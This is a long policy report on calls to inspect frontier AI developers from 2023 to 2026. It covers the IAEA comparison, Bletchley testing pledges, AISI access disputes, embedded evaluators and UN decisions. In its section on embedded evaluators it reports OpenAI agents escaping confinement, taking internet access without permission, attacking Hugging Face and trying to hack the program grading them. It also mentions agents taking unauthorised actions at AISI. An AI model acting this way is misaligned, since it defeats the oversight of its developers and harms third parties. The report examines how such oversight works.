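# The rise and retreat of support for inspecting frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2025

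## The calls of spring 2023 for an AI inspectorate

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models and largely decide what to tell the public about the results. In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, campaigners, the head of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General each proposed that outsiders should check the models. Several of them cited as an example the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Two years later, the US government and several of the same companies preferred voluntary testing and a single, light set of federal rules.

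Outside scrutiny of a developer comes in several strengths. From weakest to strongest, the steps are roughly these:

1. Published disclosure: the developer writes a report about its model, and outsiders read it.
2. Pre-deployment testing: an outside body runs tests on a model before its release, usually with access that the developer grants and can withhold.
3. Third-party audit: an independent organisation checks whether the developer keeps to stated safety rules or commitments.
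4. Embedded evaluators: outside assessors work inside the company with access like that of an employee.
5. On-site inspection: a public authority enters the premises and examines models and records, with a right of entry that does not depend on an invitation.

The order is rough, because a legally required audit can constrain a company more than an embedded evaluator whom the company can dismiss. The main division is between the first four steps and the fifth. A developer can refuse any of the first four unless a law compels it to accept, but an inspector with a right of entry does not need its permission.

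The IAEA's own inspections depend on a state's consent. The state signs an agreement with the agency, which usually requires it to declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then visit the facilities, count items, take samples, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the state's records. They check that the declared material is where the state said it was and that the state has no undeclared material. Undeclared material is much harder to check for. The agency had been inspecting Iraq for years when it learned in 1991 of a secret weapons programme there, and since 1997 it has offered states an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. As Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, the agency cannot punish violations. It reports them and can refer them to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what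 happens next.

### Five texts between March and June

The earliest call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not.

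"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the March 2023 open letter best known for proposing a six-month pause in AI training, also called for audits. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and wrote that this point was "now".

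The Future of Life Institute gave the details three weeks later in a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The institute wanted accredited auditors to certify general-purpose models before release. It complained that the United States had only a voluntary framework, under which a company could identify a risk and then accept it. It also wanted governments to monitor how data centres use their computing power, and to require chips with built-in software that would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. These last two proposals come close to the fifth step, with monitoring focused on data centres. The recommendations were not binding, and no leading lab paused.

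On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave sworn evidence to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). In his opening statement he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, Altman said he wanted an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke those licences. He wanted safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He also wanted to require independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

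A revocable licence is in some ways more demanding than an inspection, since the company has to ask before it acts. But Altman attached conditions. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, he replied that the scheme was not meant for "what these models are capable of today". It was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and he was not sure how long that would take. The Washington Times (2023) also reported that he preferred a threshold of capability to a threshold of computing power. The choice matters to an inspector because a computing threshold can be applied before training begins, by counting chips, while a capability threshold tends to apply only after somebody has tested the model.

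Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company at the hearing, argued for rules on particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she answered "I don't think so". The third witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency that could recall products afterwards.

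Altman had mentioned the IAEA only as a precedent. Six days later he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever explicitly called for inspections in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that any effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would have to answer to an international body with the power to "inspect systems, require audits", check whether developers meet safety standards and restrict how widely they deploy a model. They suggested that companies first adopt parts of such a regime voluntarily and that individual countries then put it into law.

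The same post limits its call for inspection to systems above a high capability threshold. Its subject is systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It describes the risks of the systems then on the market as about the size of those from other internet technologies, and it favors keeping models well below the threshold free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The most explicit call for inspection that spring therefore came from a developer, under terms that would have exempted all of its existing products.

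The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on 30 May. Its one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement has no addressee and does not call for inspections, audits, licences or an institution of any kind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement and that the organisers' declared aim was to "open up discussion".

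According to The Decoder's *Existential risk*, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement. None of them is among the prominent signatories the Future of Life Institute listed under its March letter. Their absence from that list proves little, and Altman had asked for audits in sworn testimony two weeks before the statement. Still, the statement committed their companies to less than the other calls that spring.

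The last of the five calls came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, at a press conference on 12 June. He said he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, as China Daily reported in *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023), and he planned a high-level advisory body to prepare for it. Global News reported his caveat that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". His support therefore had little force, since he could convene advisers but not create an inspectorate, and no government had yet offered to accept one.

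### How deep the support went

Senator Dick Durbin told the May hearing that he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Eight days after Guterres spoke, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) raised the question of what kind of regulation OpenAI wanted. *TIME* magazine had used freedom of information requests to obtain records of the company's dealings with officials about the EU's draft AI Act.

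OpenAI's main concern was that the EU's draft AI Act might class general-purpose models as "high risk", as some proposed wording would have done. The draft reserved its strictest duties, including traceability and human oversight, for systems in that class. In a seven-page white paper of September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses, and objected to an amendment that could have covered systems like ChatGPT. The paper came closest to the question of outside checks in arguing that the company should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without first waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

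The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read the white paper as a plea to "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the draft had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

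The dates weaken the charge of double-dealing somewhat. The white paper came eight months before Altman's testimony, and GPT-3 falls far below any threshold he proposed in Washington. A company can consistently want light rules for current models and strict ones for future models. But the lobbying continued into May 2023. That month, while touring world capitals and calling for global regulation, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the warning soon afterwards. OpenAI worked to reduce its own obligations under the Act, which was the only set of binding rules then under consideration. Its support for inspection required nothing of OpenAI in 2023, because it concerned systems that did not exist and an authority that nobody had founded.

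Critics also suspected that licences would favour the companies already in front. A large developer can bear the fixed costs of lawyers, paperwork and testing staff more easily than a new one. That June, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group advised a US government agency on accountability rules. Its *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023) listed among the rules' possible side effects a "consolidation of power by industry incumbents" that stifles new entrants. The group suggested that government and industry jointly pay for the computing power and staff that accountability requires, and did not conclude that governments should drop the rules.

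OpenAI answered in its May post by pointing again to the threshold, below which smaller companies and open-source projects could work without a licence. This protects a start-up that builds a modest model. It does less for one that wants to catch up with OpenAI, because such a firm would eventually have to cross the threshold, with less money and fewer lawyers. IBM answered differently. Montgomery told Durbin that her company had wanted targeted regulation for years because its business depends on trust. A scheme without licences also avoids the problem.

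### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Several objections to an "IAEA for AI" concern the differences between nuclear material and AI models. Enriched uranium is scarce, hard to make and detectable with instruments, while a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can easily copy. An inspector who finds one copy in the right place therefore learns nothing about the others. Nuclear inspectors also look for material diverted from peaceful purposes to weapons, but an inventory of AI models would not distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones. Hirono remarked at the Senate hearing that the same AI tool can write a funny joke or help with election fraud.

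Nuclear technology and frontier AI also differ in who holds them. Durbin set the nuclear examples aside because government had been involved in nuclear research "from day one", at least in the United States. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, but private firms build frontier AI, so a state that signed an AI agreement would first have to give itself powers over those firms that few states had in 2023.

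The IAEA's history also suggests that inspection could be slow to begin. Governments founded the agency in 1957, but the standard agreement under which it inspects most countries came about thirteen years later, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty had obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI agency built on that pattern might inspect every country except the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

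Wasil adds that the IAEA rested on a shared view of the danger, which the bombs of 1945 had made plain, while experts still disagree about whether and when AI could threaten global security. His main worry is enforcement. The IAEA's inspectors found Iran in violation of its obligations. Sanctions and negotiations followed, and Iran accepted extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018, which weakened it badly. The outcome depended on American politics even though the inspectors had done their job. Wasil still thinks a trusted body that establishes the facts is worth having, provided that nobody expects it to enforce anything by itself.

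Defenders of the comparison mostly concede the point about copying and propose inspecting the hardware instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count chips. The Future of Life Institute argued in its April brief that computing power is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because governments can measure it and few companies make the hardware. Altman made much the same case to Durbin, citing the chip supply chain and American power over the firms in it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) made the political argument that, with so few players in the supply chain, few parties need to agree to a verification system. The brief compares the job to the checks that airlines already make on passenger lists and banks make on identities. Its recommendations carry a disclaimer that they are not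 the UN's own position.

*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, by Miles Brundage, gives the fullest description of what inspectors would do. OpenAI thanked Brundage, among others, for help with its May 2023 post. His inspectors would visit the largest data centres to check that chips were not going missing and that nobody was carrying model files out on a thumb drive, and they would audit the systems trained there against agreed standards. He considers computing easier to watch than nuclear technology. One company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips and one, ASML, makes the machines it needs for them, whereas there are nine nuclear powers.

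Brundage also acknowledges the limits of this approach. The ten largest data centres cost billions each and are hard to hide, but the top hundred are much harder to track, and the top thousand harder still. An inspector might never notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it slowed research down. Nuclear negotiators call the interval between a state's decision to build a weapon and its completion "breakout time". The Iran deal aimed to keep that at about a year, but Brundage thinks it could be hours or less for some dangerous changes to an AI system. The chip-counting reply is therefore good but limited. An authority can count chips to learn who is able to train a very large model, and where. Auditors or on-site evaluators would have to check what the company does with the model afterwards, and the analogy with uranium is little help there.

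### Altman's return to the idea in 2026

Altman repeated the comparison on 19 February 2026 in New Delhi, at the fourth of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. In between, he had testified to the Senate a second time, in 2025, and had opposed requiring government approval before release. He said in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and that the body should above all be able to respond rapidly when circumstances change. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) is rough in places, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) and Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) give the sentence about the IAEA in nearly the same words.

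Altman's proposal in New Delhi no longer included inspection, and his speech did not mention audits, licences or tests of compliance. His wording was also weaker. In 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that the world was "likely to eventually need" such a body and that large efforts "will need to be subject to" its authority; in New Delhi he said the world "may need" one. He did say that AI "urgently" needed regulation or safeguards, but did not specify which. Most of the speech was about other themes, chiefly the danger of concentrating AI in one company or country and the need for society to build its own defences against misuse.

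The speech was short and meant for a general audience, so Altman may have left inspection out without renouncing it, and a listener who knows what the IAEA does could take it as implied. Yet in the same speech he estimated that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. In 2023 OpenAI had reserved inspection for such systems, so by his own forecast it was nearly time to set up the inspectorate. The IAEA does perform the function he named. It runs an Incident and Emergency Center, which Wasil describes as a channel for spreading information quickly in a nuclear crisis. An AI body that did only this would not need the right to enter anyone's premises.

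## The testing promised at Bletchley Park and the access that followed

While OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General talked about an inspectorate, governments were negotiating for a smaller measure, letting outsiders test models before release. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) committed to "internal and external security testing" of their systems before releasing them. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), independent experts would do part of this testing, which would cover risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

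The administration did not say who the experts were, how much access or time they would get, or what would happen to a company that skipped the tests. In a companion document, it limited the commitments that mention particular systems to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out. The promise mostly concerned models that did not exist yet, as did the inspections OpenAI had proposed two months earlier.

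### What the Bletchley participants signed up to

The British government wanted to do some of the testing itself. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies would share. Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and used it to launch the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

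People who accuse companies of breaking a promise to AISI are usually referring to this summit. The relevant document, the chair's statement of 2 November, is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which lists ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China signed the summit's broader declaration on AI safety but is not on this list.

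The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged the need to assess the risks of new models before and after deployment. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations take place, but only for models "developed within their countries" and under their own laws. On that wording, the United States has the main claim to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Britain's claim is strongest for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Another clause preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where a model is deployed but not developed, which gave Britain some basis for testing the other companies' models.

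No company promised to hand a model to AISI. The statement is not binding, gives officials no right of access and sets no penalty for refusal.

Sunak described the outcome in firmer terms than the statement did. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would jointly test models before and after release. Companies should not "mark their own homework", he said. His description didn't contradict the statement outright, but most listeners would have concluded that the companies had agreed to submit their models. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was more guarded in the same press release, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

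### Who got access, and when

The first public dispute came in April 2024, when Politico reported, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, that only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model on public sale, without giving the institute a testing period. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta objected to having a separate procedure in every country and said that his company dealt mainly with the US institute. This limited access fits the chair's statement fairly well but is harder to reconcile with Sunak's account of the agreement.

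There are reasons to doubt parts of Politico's report, which relied partly on unnamed sources. In May the *Fourth progress report* of the AI Security Institute (AISI, then under another name) said that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. It named neither the model nor its developer. At least one observer of AI policy also wrote that people at AISI and at one of the companies had said privately that Politico had it badly wrong and that Google DeepMind was not alone. Outsiders could not check this because companies keep information about unreleased models secret, so the public could not tell a refusal from an unannounced test.

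At the end of that month, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused pre-deployment access and to publish the developer's reasons. The MPs treated refusal as a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley, but the chair's statement does not go that far.

A week before the MPs reported, sixteen companies at the second AI summit in Seoul had each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Their commitments on outside scrutiny were weaker. They would consider results from external evaluators "as appropriate", and would explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in their risk assessments, "if at all". A company could therefore keep the Seoul commitments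 without ever giving AISI access to its models, provided that it disclosed this.

Access improved afterwards. *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that both companies signed memorandums in August 2024 giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to new models before and after release. The US institute and its UK counterpart, AISI, then published joint pre-release tests of one model from each company before the end of the year. AISI had tested sixteen models by November, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). That total may include tests done after release, since AISI had run at least one exercise on models already on the market. British officials still had no statutory powers and were waiting for promised legislation that would make it easier to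 work with more companies.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in July 2025, in response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). It said that for its o3 model it had provided early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and the final candidates for launch. It named the British and American institutes among its outside testers, as well as the independent groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

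By then there was already a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made the model publicly available in March 2025 and published a safety document with little detail some weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5 for safety. It did not make clear whether AISI had access to the model before its public release. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on late and incomplete disclosure, which the Seoul commitments did cover, than on access.

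Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Because the method counts only public evidence, a company that tests thoroughly but discloses nothing scores badly. The scores are therefore a limited measure of conduct, but they do indicate how much of the promised behaviour an outsider could verify two years later.

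Access did not guarantee a good test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their results less reliable.

### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Ministers said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with freedom of speech. They also gave it a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office.

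In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI was to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing, evaluate foreign models, and resist foreign rules that Washington considered burdensome.

The change in purpose was larger in Washington than in London, but the testing changed less than the purpose did. AISI had been running tests on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour since at least April 2024, all of which fit easily under "security". CAISI kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and continued testing for dangers to national security. Neither institute could compel a company to provide a model, before or after it was renamed.

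### A model withheld in September 2026

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September 2026 showed how much AISI depended on developers' goodwill. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations did get access. It said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The Next Web, which had not independently confirmed the story, said in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. British officials reportedly feared that American developers would become more protectionist.

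The relationship had looked healthy earlier in the year. In April AISI had published an evaluation of a preview of the first Mythos model, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. In August AISI's testers had caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the lab. The British government responded to the September report by pointing out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

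Miles Brundage called the episode a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex thought it exposed a flaw that had existed from the start, since an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". The Next Web suggested judging the episode by what happened at the next launch. By that test, the September decision looks like an exception, because AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. Newton-Rex's objection still applies, since Anthropic decided both times whether to give AISI access.

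### The Hugging Face incident and the case for evaluators inside

By then an incident at OpenAI had shown a more basic limit of testing before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by running it as a group of agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents worked together to escape their confinement and regained internet access without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and performed more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Hugging Face reported the attack to the police.

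All of this happened before AISI or CAISI would normally see a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the finished version could have caught the incident, because the danger arose during development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester who receives only the model cannot see. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

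Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He acknowledged similar but milder incidents at Anthropic.

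Amodei's first proposal was that every frontier developer should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its competitors did, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also backed the idea. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

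### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work under the new arrangement. The security group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's attack. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

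METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

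METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, illustrates the effect of redaction. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but the assessment discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had described three weeks before, though the two sets of terms may belong to separate agreements. Readers learned that important evidence was missing and roughly what it concerned, and had to trust METR for the rest.

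OpenAI's version is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
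- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce reviews the company's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, chiefly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. To Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this looked much like contract work.

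Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for access. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning that models produce before they answer. They can also work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about any such model. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

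Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors in OpenAI's pilot seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to deter anyone with a complaint. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily inviting credible critics. He concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge but plausibly meets the looser promise that companies made in a White House accord in September.

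### Evaluators compared with inspectors

Anthropic and Amodei compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent if the company pays them, or if they earn a fraction of what the company's employees earn and hope to join them.

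The arrangements that followed address part of this problem. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies, including AISI. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot. The salary gap and the attraction of a job at the company remain.

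Karpf's point about compulsion is harder to answer. Embedded evaluators may see far more, including training records and internal systems, than AISI does when it receives a model shortly before launch. A public inspector might see no more than they do, but could demand a document that the company would prefer to withhold. METR and the others can report that OpenAI or Anthropic refused them something, but they cannot make either company hand it over.

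## What the UN, the Paris summit and the European Union decided

Between 2023 and 2026, three groups of governments considered whether to require AI developers, by treaty or law, to accept outside scrutiny. The UN put off creating an international agency, the Paris summit turned mostly to other subjects, and the European Union gave its officials a legal right to examine the most capable models.

### The agency the UN postponed

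Guterres convened his advisory body in October 2023, four months after saying he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They included officials, academics and executives of companies that an inspectorate would have examined. James Manyika of Google was one of the two chairs, and Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were members. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, was also a member. All served in a personal capacity. The executives' membership is not evidence that their companies blocked an agency, though it invites suspicion.

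The UN AI Advisory Body produced its thirty-page interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), within two months, as Kaye (2024) noted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*. The report listed seven functions that institutions should perform, beginning with scanning the horizon for risks, but did not propose an institution to perform them. The two that bear on inspection came last: the sixth was monitoring risks and coordinating the response to emergencies, and the seventh was holding developers and states to agreed norms. The members wrote that they could not rule out a need for binding rules and enforcement at the global level.

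The body's terms of reference allowed it to go further in a second report and recommend the functions, form and timing of a new agency. It declined. In the final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members wrote that they "do not currently recommend establishing such an agency". They recommended seven lighter things instead:

- an international scientific panel
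- a twice-yearly policy dialogue
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network for training officials and researchers
- a global fund
- a framework for training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

None of these would have a right to see a model or a company's records. Governments would use the dialogue to share news of serious AI incidents, but only voluntarily.

Monitoring, verification and enforcement moved to the closing pages, which described them as powers that governments might want later. The members gave three reasons. Large international institutions are hard to build. Governments rarely agree on a response before they agree on the science, so the panel came first on the list. The IAEA's founding bargain dealt with weapons that are expensive to make and difficult to hide, and weaponised AI is unlikely to be either.

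They had also chosen to concentrate on near-term risks, and a survey they commissioned in May 2024 helps explain why an inspectorate did not seem urgent. In it, 348 experts from 68 countries rated how much they worried that each of fourteen kinds of harm would become substantially worse over the next eighteen months. Damage to the integrity of information ranked at or near the top. The experts worried least about AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended and about unintended interactions among AI systems. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was arguably a case of both. It happened after the eighteen months had ended, so the experts were not wrong, but the survey shows that the UN's decision reflected the concerns of mid-2024.

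The members did say that governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence.

This argument is awkward because the members warned that AI develops so quickly and opaquely that a response may come too late if it waits for a threat to emerge, yet they wanted governments to wait until they could see one. Their solution was to have the scientific panel watch for threats. A panel can give early warning based on what companies publish or choose to share, but the members proposed no way for it to learn what companies withhold.

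The General Assembly then adopted a reduced version of the plan, creating the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), the panel consists of forty experts who write an annual report, and the dialogue is a yearly meeting of states, companies and campaigners. Military AI is out of scope. The think tank judged the new bodies "mostly powerless" but also the most inclusive forum on AI in the world. Their secretariat would apparently depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms.

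The United States opposed even this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The United States voted against the panel's forty members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026. The dialogue's first full session was due in Geneva that summer. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can compel a developer to answer questions, so their work in 2026 could inform an inspectorate but not substitute for one.

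The older idea returned in the autumn of 2026, when Finland and Norway led a call for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed the call and the EU backed it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, promised to keep pursuing an agreement despite American resistance. President Trump had dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". Unless the United States joined, the body would have no authority over the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

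### Paris and New Delhi

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU mainly warned of danger, including possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. They also held that the developers of these models bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. A smaller group of countries went a little further in a separate statement on testing.

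The statement from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 focused instead on "inclusive and sustainable" AI: access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use, and the concentration of the market in a few firms. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but added nothing on testing. Paris ended the run of summits at which each host asked developers to do more on safety, though it did not remove any power to inspect them, since Bletchley had not created one.

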